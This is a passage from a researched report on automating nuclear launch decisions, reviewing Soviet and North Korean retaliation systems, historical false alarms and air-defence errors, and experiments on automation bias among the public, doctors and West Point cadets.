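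Former insiders also disagree about whether the Soviet Union ever removed the crew. Korobushin said that the system would launch all the remaining missiles without anyone pushing a button. When Hines asked about earthquakes, he added that it was switched off outside a crisis. Nine months later Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told Hines and colleagues that he and his staff had designed an automatic trigger, but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, had rejected it on Korobushin's advice. General Andrian Danilevich, who advised the General Staff on doctrine, also recalled that the Soviets considered an automatic trigger too dangerous. Most plausibly, the Soviets deployed the sensors and the communications rockets but kept the crew.

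Yarynich defended Perimeter as a protection against hasty decisions. A leader who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow even if the warning proved true and he died. This argument is serious because the system required actual explosions, which a false radar track could not have produced. It would have relieved some of the pressure to launch on warning. But a system that people switch on only in a crisis is active when an accidental explosion or a communications failure is easiest to mistake for an attack. RAND, an American research organisation, treats Dead Hand falsely indicating an attack as one of three main scenarios for inadvertent nuclear conflict. The other two begin with a false alarm in an early-warning system and with a conventional war near Russia.

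Little is certain about Perimeter today. *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019) reports that the commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces confirmed in 2011 that the system existed and was on combat duty. Ryabikhin, a Russian arms control specialist, considers most other public information rumour, including reports that AI software runs the system's central component. An Interfax headline of November 2018, translated in Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*, announced the system's modernisation. Two years later President Putin told officials to keep upgrading nuclear command systems in general, The Moscow Times (2020) reported. Neither report establishes whether the bunker crew still has a role.

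### North Korea's law and an American proposal

North Korea has written automatic retaliation into law. Its September 2022 law on nuclear policy gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the nuclear forces. It also requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan decided in advance, if a hostile attack endangers the system that controls those forces. A year later, the country amended its constitution to include its policy of building up nuclear forces. North Korea has reason to fear a decapitation strike, since South Korean war plans openly include strikes on the North's leaders.

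The law sets a lower threshold than Perimeter did. Danger to the command system is enough, and a conventional attack could create it without any nuclear explosion. But the law does not mention a machine. "Automatically" could mean that sensors trigger the launch, or that surviving officers must fire without waiting for an order. The second arrangement would be pre-delegation, which is easier to set up and needs no advanced technology.

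In 2019 two American deterrence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed that the United States consider its own Dead Hand. They argued that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave so little time to respond that an attack could cripple American NC3 before anyone ordered retaliation. They concluded that the country might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence" (quoted in Schwartz and Horowitz, *Out of the Loop*, 2025).

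Few specialists agree, even among those who favour AI in other nuclear roles. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams argued in 2021 that AI could improve early warning and arms control verification, but that accountable people must make the moral judgement about using nuclear weapons. Developers also have no data from real nuclear wars to train such a system on, and an enemy might hack it to start a war or disable retaliation. A system that acted before the first warhead landed would lose one of Perimeter's main protections, because it could not wait for an explosion to confirm the attack. A false warning might then be enough to start a war.

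The proposal also assumes that destroying the command system would prevent retaliation. The weak point for submarines at sea is getting an order to them, and more robust communications would address that without letting a machine decide whether to launch.

### Making a threat believable

Automation might also help a state frighten an opponent into giving way. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such confrontations to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. The political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz reasoned that handing the launch decision to a computer would have a similar effect,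 because a computer would carry out the threat regardless of the consequences unless someone programmed it to consider them.

They tested the idea in three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the first version, Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there, without explicitly mentioning nuclear weapons. In the second, which the same participants then read, he threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries at the first sign of such an attack. This threat had two forms, one in which people kept control of the launch and one in which AI would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or aircraft. In both forms, participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order.

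The first experiment, in September 2023, involved 800 members of the public. Explicit nuclear threats had a large effect, whoever controlled the weapons. The share who thought Russia was more likely than not to use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed the line rose from 35% after the vague threat to 56% after an explicit one. Support for using missiles and strike aircraft to defend Estonia fell from 54% to 45%.

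For the second experiment, in February 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz removed a sentence stating that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. That sentence might have exaggerated the effect of automation. In October 2024 they gave the milder wording to members of parliament (MPs), each of whom read both forms of the explicit threat. The table compares the automated threat with the human-controlled one.

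| Measure | Public, 2023 (800 people) | Public, 2024 (about 1,060 people) | MPs, 2024 (117 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Over 12 percentage points higher | Higher | No significant difference (0.56 points) |
| Unwillingness to cross Putin's line | Higher | No significant difference | Higher by 0.18 on a 7-point scale |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 percentage points higher | Higher | No significant difference (1.61 points) |

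Automation made the public believe the threat more, but it did not consistently make them yield. In the first public sample, 20% strongly opposed crossing the line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9% when it was not. Among MPs, automation reduced support for crossing the line by about nine percentage points, although they put the chance of Russian nuclear use at nearly the same level for the automated threat (39.1%) and the human-controlled one (38.5%).

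Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, and may have preferred a limited loss to an unclear risk of catastrophe. MPs may also have thought that voters would more readily forgive a retreat if the threat was unprecedented. The experiments do not directly support either explanation, and a small sample of MPs answering hypothetical questions cannot establish how a cabinet would act. The evidence that automation helps a state get its way is therefore suggestive but weak.

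Explicit nuclear threats also had drawbacks for the country making them. Compared with the vague warning, they made the public see Russia as more dangerous, increased support for significantly higher defence spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament. Automation did not significantly add to these reactions, possibly because they were already strong. A government that had decided to make an explicit threat would therefore provoke little additional public hostility by automating it, though it would still risk a malfunction.

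In the experiments, Russia also did not have to prove that the system exists, which is the hardest part of making such a threat. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that a state would be very reluctant to reveal the source code, and that any advantage from automation would give states a reason to bluff. They reply that a threat can work even if it is not fully believed, and that a leader who is losing a war, or who is known to distrust the army, might seem capable of carrying it out. But a successful bluff would give a state the benefits of automation without the danger, which weakens the incentive to build a real system.

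### Cyberattacks on nuclear command

Players in crisis wargames turned to automation for a more defensive reason. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes the games, which involved 580 players in 115 teams. Each team played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. The neighbour stirred up an uprising in a contested region in the first scenario, then invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces in the second.

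The teams differed only in what they learned about cyber weapons. Some learned that they could hack the neighbour's NC3, some that the neighbour could hack theirs, some both and some neither. Either attack was very likely to work and would stop the victim from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown period.

In these games, no team without the cyber weapon to hack its neighbour used nuclear weapons, even if its own NC3 was vulnerable. Many researchers had expected a state with vulnerable NC3 to strike first, before it lost the ability to strike at all. No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 21% of teams that had the cyber weapon and were not vulnerable used nuclear weapons, as did 11% of teams that had it and were vulnerable. Many vulnerable players said that their weakness made them more cautious.

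However, many teams tried to compensate for the weakness by delegating or automating launch authority. One team planned to let lower commanders retaliate after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3, and to tell the neighbour about this. Under this plan, a computer failure that looked like hacking could have led to a nuclear launch. Another team planned to announce that every nuclear site could retaliate automatically if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war.

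Schneider and colleagues write of "many teams" without giving a number, so it is unclear how common this reaction was. The cyberattack was also probably more powerful than a real one would be against a system with many backups, and only about 16% of the players had nuclear expertise. Still, the players arrived at these plans quickly, and the attacks they feared were plausible within the game, since at least 82% of the teams that could hack the neighbour's NC3 in the second scenario chose to do it.

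### Would a government give up control?

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no government will ever hand over the launch decision to AI. Elected leaders have too much confidence in their own judgement, and voters would punish them for proposing it. Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power, and in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has the authority to launch. The commentary also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests by the Chinese military, none of which sought AI for nuclear decisions.

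The argument is persuasive when the leader is alive and able to communicate, but weaker for retaliation after his death. A system like Perimeter takes no power from him while he lives and is meant to carry out his wishes afterwards. An autocrat's reluctance to share power could even lead him to favour automation, since the usual alternative is to trust generals with the weapons.

Soviet history gives the sceptics better support. The Soviet leadership feared decapitation, and its engineers had a design for a fully automatic trigger, but by most accounts it still kept people in the bunker. A future government is therefore more likely to build a system with automatic sensors and a small crew that it switches on in a crisis than one that runs unattended at all times. Such a system could meet many definitions of human control while giving the crew little chance to detect an error.

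### What a ban on automated launch would prevent

A ban would make it unlawful for a machine to fire nuclear weapons without a person's authorisation, and a system with no crew would be hard to defend as compliant. The ban would probably do most to discourage states from using automation for blackmail, because a state that wants to frighten an opponent with an automated system has to announce it, and under a treaty it would be admitting a violation. Schwartz and Horowitz favour a binding agreement, with matching domestic laws, because states have more to lose by cheating on public commitments, though they concede that checking compliance might be impossible.

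A system built purely for retaliation could stay secret, as Perimeter did for years. Inspectors who visited in peacetime might find it switched off, with a crew on duty. Satellite images would not show whether the crew could refuse to launch, because that would depend on their orders, their training and the software.

A ban would also not cover pre-delegation, which leaves the launch to a person. If governments gave up automation but still feared decapitation, some might delegate more widely instead, as some of the wargame teams did. False sensor data could still mislead whoever authorises the launch.

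Governments can reduce the motive to automate or delegate launch decisions by making their forces and communications harder to destroy. Schneider and colleagues recommend networks with many separate routes and no critical hub, so that an attacker cannot count on disabling them. To prepare for the loss of the government without an automatic trigger, each British prime minister writes sealed instructions for the commanders of the missile submarines. The commanders would open them only after concluding that an attack had destroyed the government, and they would have time to make sure.

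## What people caught and missed in past warning failures

Warning systems have several times reported nuclear attacks that were not happening, and no state has launched in response. Supporters of human control credit people with preventing a launch. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980) told the Senate Armed Services Committee that computers had produced false data but "the human part correctly evaluated it and prevented any irrevocable reaction". According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Man Who Saved the World*, a Soviet officer may have averted all-out nuclear war in 1983.

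According to the records, people recognised the false alarms, usually within minutes, but in the American cases they could check evidence that the fault had not affected. Air-defence crews who lacked such evidence, or did not use it, shot down civilian and friendly aircraft.

### A simulated attack on live screens, 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US-Canadian warning headquarters in Colorado, showed a mass Soviet attack. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, puts the number of missiles shown at 1,400. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran America's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. The false warning came from a test scenario that had somehow entered the live system.

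Defence Secretary Harold Brown described the response to the false alarm in a memo to President Carter, which is included in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies within 60 seconds because some sensor data reached them without passing through NORAD's computer. The infrared satellites were working normally and had seen no launches. The radars were also working and had detected no submarine-launched missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200. A senior Pentagon officer called a threat assessment conference, one level below the conference that includes the president, and the participants rejected the warning in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time as eight minutes.

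By then, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, without the president aboard, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, adds that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their aircraft. But Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces. Although Brown had an interest in reassuring the president, he wrote within two weeks of the event and had access to the commands' own reports, so his account is probably more reliable.

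The failure came earlier, when NORAD tested software on the computer that handled real warnings. NORAD officers had seen the problem and asked for a separate test computer, but there was no money for one. The Air Force later spent $16 million on a separate test site, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors.

After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that investigators could not reproduce the failure and did not know whether a person, the computer or both had caused it. Press reports had blamed someone for loading the wrong training tape, and that explanation persisted. The officers on duty had rejected the warning without needing to know its cause.

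### A faulty chip, 1980

The false alarms of the following summer were less convincing and lasted longer. NORAD continually tested its lines to the other command posts by sending messages formatted as attack warnings, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route, so it never showed the false numbers, and NORAD could not see what it was sending to the other command posts.

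*False Missile Alert* (1980), another US Department of Defense memo from Brown to Carter, reports that on 28 May 1980, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. The Pentagon's backup command post briefly showed 9,000. Officers took no alert action, but NORAD began a technical investigation.

Shortly before 2:30 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. Hart and Goldwater report that SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller still sent bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines, within about two minutes of the first false reading. The screen cleared and the crews shut the engines down, but then the screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Twelve minutes into the alarm, the Pentagon's screen also began to show missiles, including 220 that had supposedly already landed.

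Air Force personnel later told the senators' investigators why they had disbelieved all this within minutes. No sensor had detected a missile, the numbers didn't follow a sequence that a real attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different numbers. But the alert still lasted more than half an hour. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, used declassified documents to reconstruct it on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023). In his timeline, the Pentagon's duty officer called a first conference at 2:39, NORAD judged the data false at 2:40, and the duty officer escalated to a threat assessment conference at 2:49, which caused an airborne command post in the Pacific to take off.

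Hart and Goldwater accepted the explanation that the duty officer escalated in order to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this far too generous. He thinks the officers were following checklists that had no step for questioning the display, and they did not feel free to add one.

On 6 June NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to reproduce the fault. The fault recurred, and SAC again sent its crews to start their engines. Ending the alert took 17 minutes, even though people throughout the command system now knew that the computer was producing false warnings. The senators defended SAC's reaction as prudent, because missiles from a nearby submarine could destroy parked bombers within minutes and starting an engine commits nobody to an attack. That is a fair defence of the rule, but the rule left little room for individual judgement, because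 it told SAC's duty officer to alert the crews on any indication of an attack. After these incidents, SAC changed the instructions so that, under most conditions, the officer would first compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data.

The alarm may also have come close to reaching the president. Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later ran the CIA, retold a story he had heard from Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, woke Brzezinski at three in the morning and eventually reported 2,200 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom rang back to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates dated the call to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The later date fits the hour and the number of missiles, since SAC's screen had shown 2,020 land-based and 200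 submarine-launched missiles. If the story is accurate, the alarm reached the White House well before word that duty officers had doubted it almost from the start.

These officers had a lot of practice with another kind of false alarm. From January 1979 to June 1980 they held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor detections or changes to the sensors, and another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. NORAD thought that computers and communications equipment generated a false warning perhaps two or three times a year, but it had kept no records of such cases before June 1980.

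### Petrov's guess, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow when the satellite system reported an American missile launch, followed by four more. Relations with the West were very tense. The United States was preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*), and a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

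Petrov decided in under five minutes, largely on a guess, that the report was false, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*. He reasoned mainly that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, Physics Today notes. He had spent much of his career fine-tuning the system's software, and the Soviet Union had put the system into service in late 1982 before it was fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). Ground radar showed nothing, but this was weak evidence at first because real missiles would not have come into radar view until some minutes later. Investigators eventually traced the alarm to sunlight reflected off cloud tops, which a filtering program had failed to remove, RFE/RL reports.

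An alert had already gone automatically to the general staff when Petrov reported up the chain that he believed the alarm was false. In the popular version, he instead kept the alarm from his superiors and so prevented a retaliatory launch. Podvig praises Petrov's decision but doubts that it averted a war (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2022). The popular version assumes that the Soviet Union was ready to launch as soon as its early-warning system reported missiles, but General Korobushin's account of waiting for radar confirmation suggests that it was not. Petrov was several levels below anyone who could order a launch, and if he had called the alarm real, those above him would probably still have waited for the radars.

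Petrov spared his superiors several minutes of believing that an attack was under way, at a time when they half expected one. But his reasoning, that a real attack would involve more than five missiles, would have failed in other cases. The screens in the 1979 false alarm showed far more than five, so an officer who judged by numbers alone would have taken it for a real attack.

### A real rocket, 1995

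On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya, off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators correctly detected a large rocket climbing from a region where American submarines might operate, and it initially flew like a submarine-launched missile. Seeing only one rocket was not reassuring this time, because a single warhead exploding at high altitude could have blinded Russia's radars ahead of a larger strike.

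Norway had told Moscow about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crews. The warning went up the chain of command, and President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes, continued tracking showed that the rocket was flying away from Russia. It came down near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch.

Some Western writers consider this incident the most dangerous moment since the Cold War. Sceptics reply that Yeltsin, then fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya, had reason to advertise his vigilance, and no public record shows that anyone proposed a launch. Unlike in the other cases, the sensor had detected a real rocket. A second sensor would have confirmed the detection, but the crews needed to know who had launched the rocket and why.

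### Crews that fired

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The ship's Aegis combat system, which combines radar with weapons control, correctly recorded a climbing aircraft that was transmitting a civilian code, but crew members told the captain that an F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship and gaining speed.

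The navy's investigators recovered the recorded data and found that the system had worked properly. One operator had reported a military identification code, which probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. Colleagues then seem to have interpreted later readings to fit an attack. They had reason to expect one. Intelligence reports had warned of Iranian action around the Fourth of July holiday, and a year earlier Iraqi missiles had killed 37 sailors on the USS *Stark*, whose crew had not defended the ship in time. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of a possible threat, and spent part of that time directing the gun battle.

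During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence crews made the opposite mistake. On 23 March a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base and killed both airmen. The computer had classified the descending aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and the crew received no reply from the Tornado's identification equipment. They had about a minute to decide. A British board of inquiry found that the classification criteria were too broad and that the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. The battery's own communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew had little access to the wider air picture. On 2 April another Patriot unit killed an American navy pilot, Nathan White, after the system mistook his F/A-18 for a ballistic missile.

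The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation was designed for heavy missile attacks and was poorly suited to this war. Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Anything on a Patriot screen was therefore far more likely to be friendly than hostile, but the crews' training and displays encouraged them to assume the opposite. Psychologists call this readiness to follow a machine's wrong advice automation bias, and have studied it in experiments.

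### Why the outcomes differed

In 1979 and 1980, officers could check the warning on their screens against sensor data that had not passed through the faulty equipment. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had almost nothing to check the computer's classification against. On the *Vincennes*, the correct altitude was available on the consoles, but in the middle of a battle the captain relied on what people called out to him. Independent evidence therefore helps only if someone has the time and the habit of checking it.

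Podvig worries that AI could take this advantage away. In 1980 the screen showed only numbers, and officers still gave them a lot of weight even though the sensors contradicted them. He argues that if an AI program had produced a full assessment instead, a call to NORAD might not have settled the matter, because NORAD might not have known how the program reached its result.

Officers facing a nuclear alarm also had more time and could take precautions that were reversible. SAC could start its engines and later shut them down, whereas the *Vincennes* and Patriot crews had to choose between firing and perhaps being hit. But a nuclear warning can be just as short. Odom's *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) says that on 3 October 1979 a West Coast radar reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile that would land off Oregon. Odom, who was on the conference call,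 told Brzezinski that he had wondered how to use the "remaining four or five minutes" (National Security Archive, *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, 2022). The radar had picked up part of an old rocket falling out of orbit. Because the error began in the radar, rechecking its data would not have exposed it.

Knowing how the warning system could fail helped Petrov, while the Patriot crews had learned little in training about spotting false alarms. Whether people expected an attack probably mattered as much. Wright attributes some of the scepticism in November 1979 to fairly low tension between the superpowers, a few weeks before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan sharply raised it. The Patriot crews who fired were already in combat. Petrov is the main exception, since he doubted the warning in one of the tensest years of the Cold War.

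There are too few cases to establish which condition matters most, particularly because the Patriot crews faced several at once. They had little time, little outside information and strong reasons to expect missiles. This combination is worrying for nuclear decisions because a crisis would probably produce it.

### What the nuclear record cannot show

The nuclear false alarms that historians can study all ended safely, because one that led to nuclear war might have left few people to study it. This would be true whether human checks were excellent or were mediocre and helped by luck. People do survive to study air-defence errors, and that record includes disasters. The thousands of routine conferences at NORAD are good evidence that trained people can dismiss ordinary false detections, but much weaker evidence of how they would handle a rare, convincing error in the middle of a war.

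The record is also incomplete. The public did not learn of the 28 May 1980 alarm until the National Security Archive published Brown's memo in 2012, and outsiders know of the Soviet cases mostly through interviews and memoirs. Blair, the former missile officer, reported that American warning failures continued after 1980 without triggering alerts.

Official bodies disagree about how close any of these alarms came to a launch. GAO wrote in 1981 that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis", and told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Senators Hart and Goldwater flatly denied that the United States had been close to nuclear war. The senators' judgement is better supported, because their investigation examined what the command posts had done, while the 1981 audit was mainly about how NORAD bought and managed its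 computers. The conference that brings in the president had never met, and Carter would still have had to believe the warning and order a launch.

However, that only shows how close the errors came to a launch under the conditions of those particular nights. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, argues that the same errors could have turned out worse during a serious political crisis or if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests, according to the National Security Archive's summary. American precautions could also have alarmed the Soviets. When reporters asked whether Soviet officers might react to an American alert and start a chain reaction, a US defence official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

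Many of the reassuring accounts came from officials who were responsible for the system. Brown told Carter in 1979 that events had shown the system to be fundamentally sound. Seven months and three false alarms later, Brown called the situation "very serious", though he still trusted the human safeguards. In a memo to Brzezinski after the June alarms, *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, Odom pressed for an outside commission, arguing that the Joint Chiefs and SAC "cannot be left to review the problems alone".

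## Whether people correct a machine that is wrong

Past false alarms and air-defence errors are too few to show how often people correct a machine, so researchers use experiments in which they control when the machine is wrong. Most participants have been doctors, students or members of the public, but a recent experiment tested future officers at the US Military Academy at West Point.

### Trusting a machine too much or too little

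Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. People make an error of commission when they follow a machine's wrong advice, as when a warning officer endorses a program's false report of a launch. They make an error of omission when they fail to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, an officer might overlook a sensor fault because the program did not flag it, which could also prolong a false alarm.

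Software can reduce people's errors when it works, but when it fails, they can make more errors than they would without it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested a program that warns of dangerous prescriptions. Correct alerts reduced prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect ones increased them by 86.6%. When the program failed to give an alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people who had no program.

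People can also reject a machine's advice when it is right, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. The crew of the *Vincennes* arguably did so in 1988. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, warns that too much or too little trust could skew nuclear decisions even if the AI works properly. Officers taught only to distrust AI might therefore ignore a program that correctly identified an alarm as false.

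### Why rare errors are hard to catch

People have a reason to keep checking a program that makes mistakes every day, but if it has been right for years, they learn that checking finds nothing and may have stopped by the time it fails. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* summarises research that found people monitor highly reliable systems less carefully. In one experiment, people caught more failures when the machine was less reliable, but they still did worse than people who worked without it, so making a program less reliable would not solve the problem.

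Operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error, according to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*. Ten million hours is more than 1,100 years of continuous operation, so most operators of such a system would never see it fail. The crew of a warning program reliable enough for nuclear use would be in a similar position. The program might still lower the total risk by making fewer errors, but the crew would probably catch a smaller share of them.

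Wrong suggestions from a machine can greatly reduce the accuracy of even experienced professionals. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

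Researchers disagree about how far such results apply to professionals. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals. If so, a conference of officers may not correct an error that one officer would miss. But the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine relied on online workers with no stake in the task, whereas all four that did not find the bias tested experts on tasks from their own field. Warning officers' expertise may therefore make them less prone to the bias, although the radiologists were experts too.

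### How knowledge of AI affects reliance on it

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested whether people who know more about AI rely on it differently in a military task. The study surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided from features such as wing and tail shape whether each belonged to their own country or an adversary.

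After five practice rounds with feedback, participants completed ten rounds with a time limit of ten or seven seconds. In most of these, they gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn told participants that the advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that this source had either undergone extensive testing and training or was still undergoing it. They randomised these descriptions and whether the advice was correct.

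Horowitz and Kahn also scored each participant's background in AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background changed their answer after about 20% of the AI's recommendations, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. They attribute the higher rate in the moderate group to people knowing enough to feel confident about AI but not enough to recognise its limits.

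The advice was often right, so a changed answer was not necessarily a mistake, and these percentages do not show whether people relied on AI too much. Some evidence suggests that people with more background in AI relied on it more wisely. Among participants who had done badly in the practice rounds, the accuracy of their decisions to follow AI advice rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

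The result for people with the most background is uncertain because only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both questions in the AI quiz fully correctly. Horowitz and Kahn also compared people who already differed in background, without teaching anyone about AI. Still, their findings are a reason to be careful with short introductory courses, which might make sceptical officers overconfident.

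### The West Point experiment

For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 West Point cadets in May 2025. They call the results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The cadets were volunteers from a compulsory international relations course and received a tiny amount of course credit. The comparison group was the 702 participants in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

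The main analysis covered only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. Kahn and colleagues counted it as automation bias when participants switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, and as algorithm aversion when they did not switch after correct advice.

| Measure | West Point cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
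| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of those rounds | 3.9% (20 rounds) | 9.0% (143 rounds) |
| Rejected correct advice, as a share of those rounds | 44.4% (229 rounds) | 45.1% (718 rounds) |
| Adjusted chance of following the advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

When the AI was wrong, it misled the cadets about one time in 12 and the public more than one time in six. These adjusted rates, shown in the last row, are higher than the 3.9% and 9.0% because they count only rounds in which the advice was wrong. The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those with correct advice. About half the advice was wrong, so leaving out the rounds with correct advice roughly doubles the rates. Kahn and colleagues also adjusted for age, sex, practice results and participants' background in and attitudes to AI, but this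 changed the rates little.

The figures for algorithm aversion do not establish how often people refused a correction they needed. Kahn and colleagues write that they selected rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the totals of 516 and 1,592 are close to the number of easier rounds in which participants would have received AI advice of any kind. The 45% therefore probably includes many people who were right at first and kept their answer when the AI agreed. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

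The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust, and in real life a tested system usually deserves more trust. In the experiment, however, the "tested" adviser was wrong just as often. If a certified warning program failed in conditions its testers had not considered, officers who relied on the certificate could make the same mistake.

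### How much of the difference training explains

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets less prone to automation bias, but say they cannot prove it. People choose to apply to West Point, and the academy selects among them. The public survey also took place in 2022, three years before the cadets took part, and many people became familiar with AI chatbots in between.

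Another problem is that the public scored 52% in practice, hardly better than guessing between two answers, even without a time limit. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice. The cadets may simply have been better at the task or tried harder. Adjusting for practice results did not remove the difference between the groups, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill and effort.

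Participants' background in AI also did not predict who would follow wrong advice once Kahn and colleagues controlled for the other factors. It probably would have if learning about AI had protected the cadets. The measure of AI background may have been too crude to detect the effect, or something else about the cadets may have mattered more, such as their training in making decisions under pressure.

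In a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, doctors trained in using AI still scored lower on diagnostic reasoning when some of its recommendations were wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Doctors whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three cases scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those who received unaltered ones, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial did not test whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

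The 2010 review goes further and states that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That is probably too strong if it means that training has no effect. Experiments with planted errors suggest that training helps, and later evidence suggests that better presentation of AI advice does too. But no study has found a form of training that eliminates the bias.

The West Point experiment may also understate the problem because participants had to answer before they saw the advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research finding that people over-rely on AI less when they have to commit to a decision first. A warning officer often cannot do that, because the software's alert may be the first sign that anything has happened. The experiment also did not test errors of omission, since participants could change an answer only after receiving advice.

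### What is different about nuclear warning

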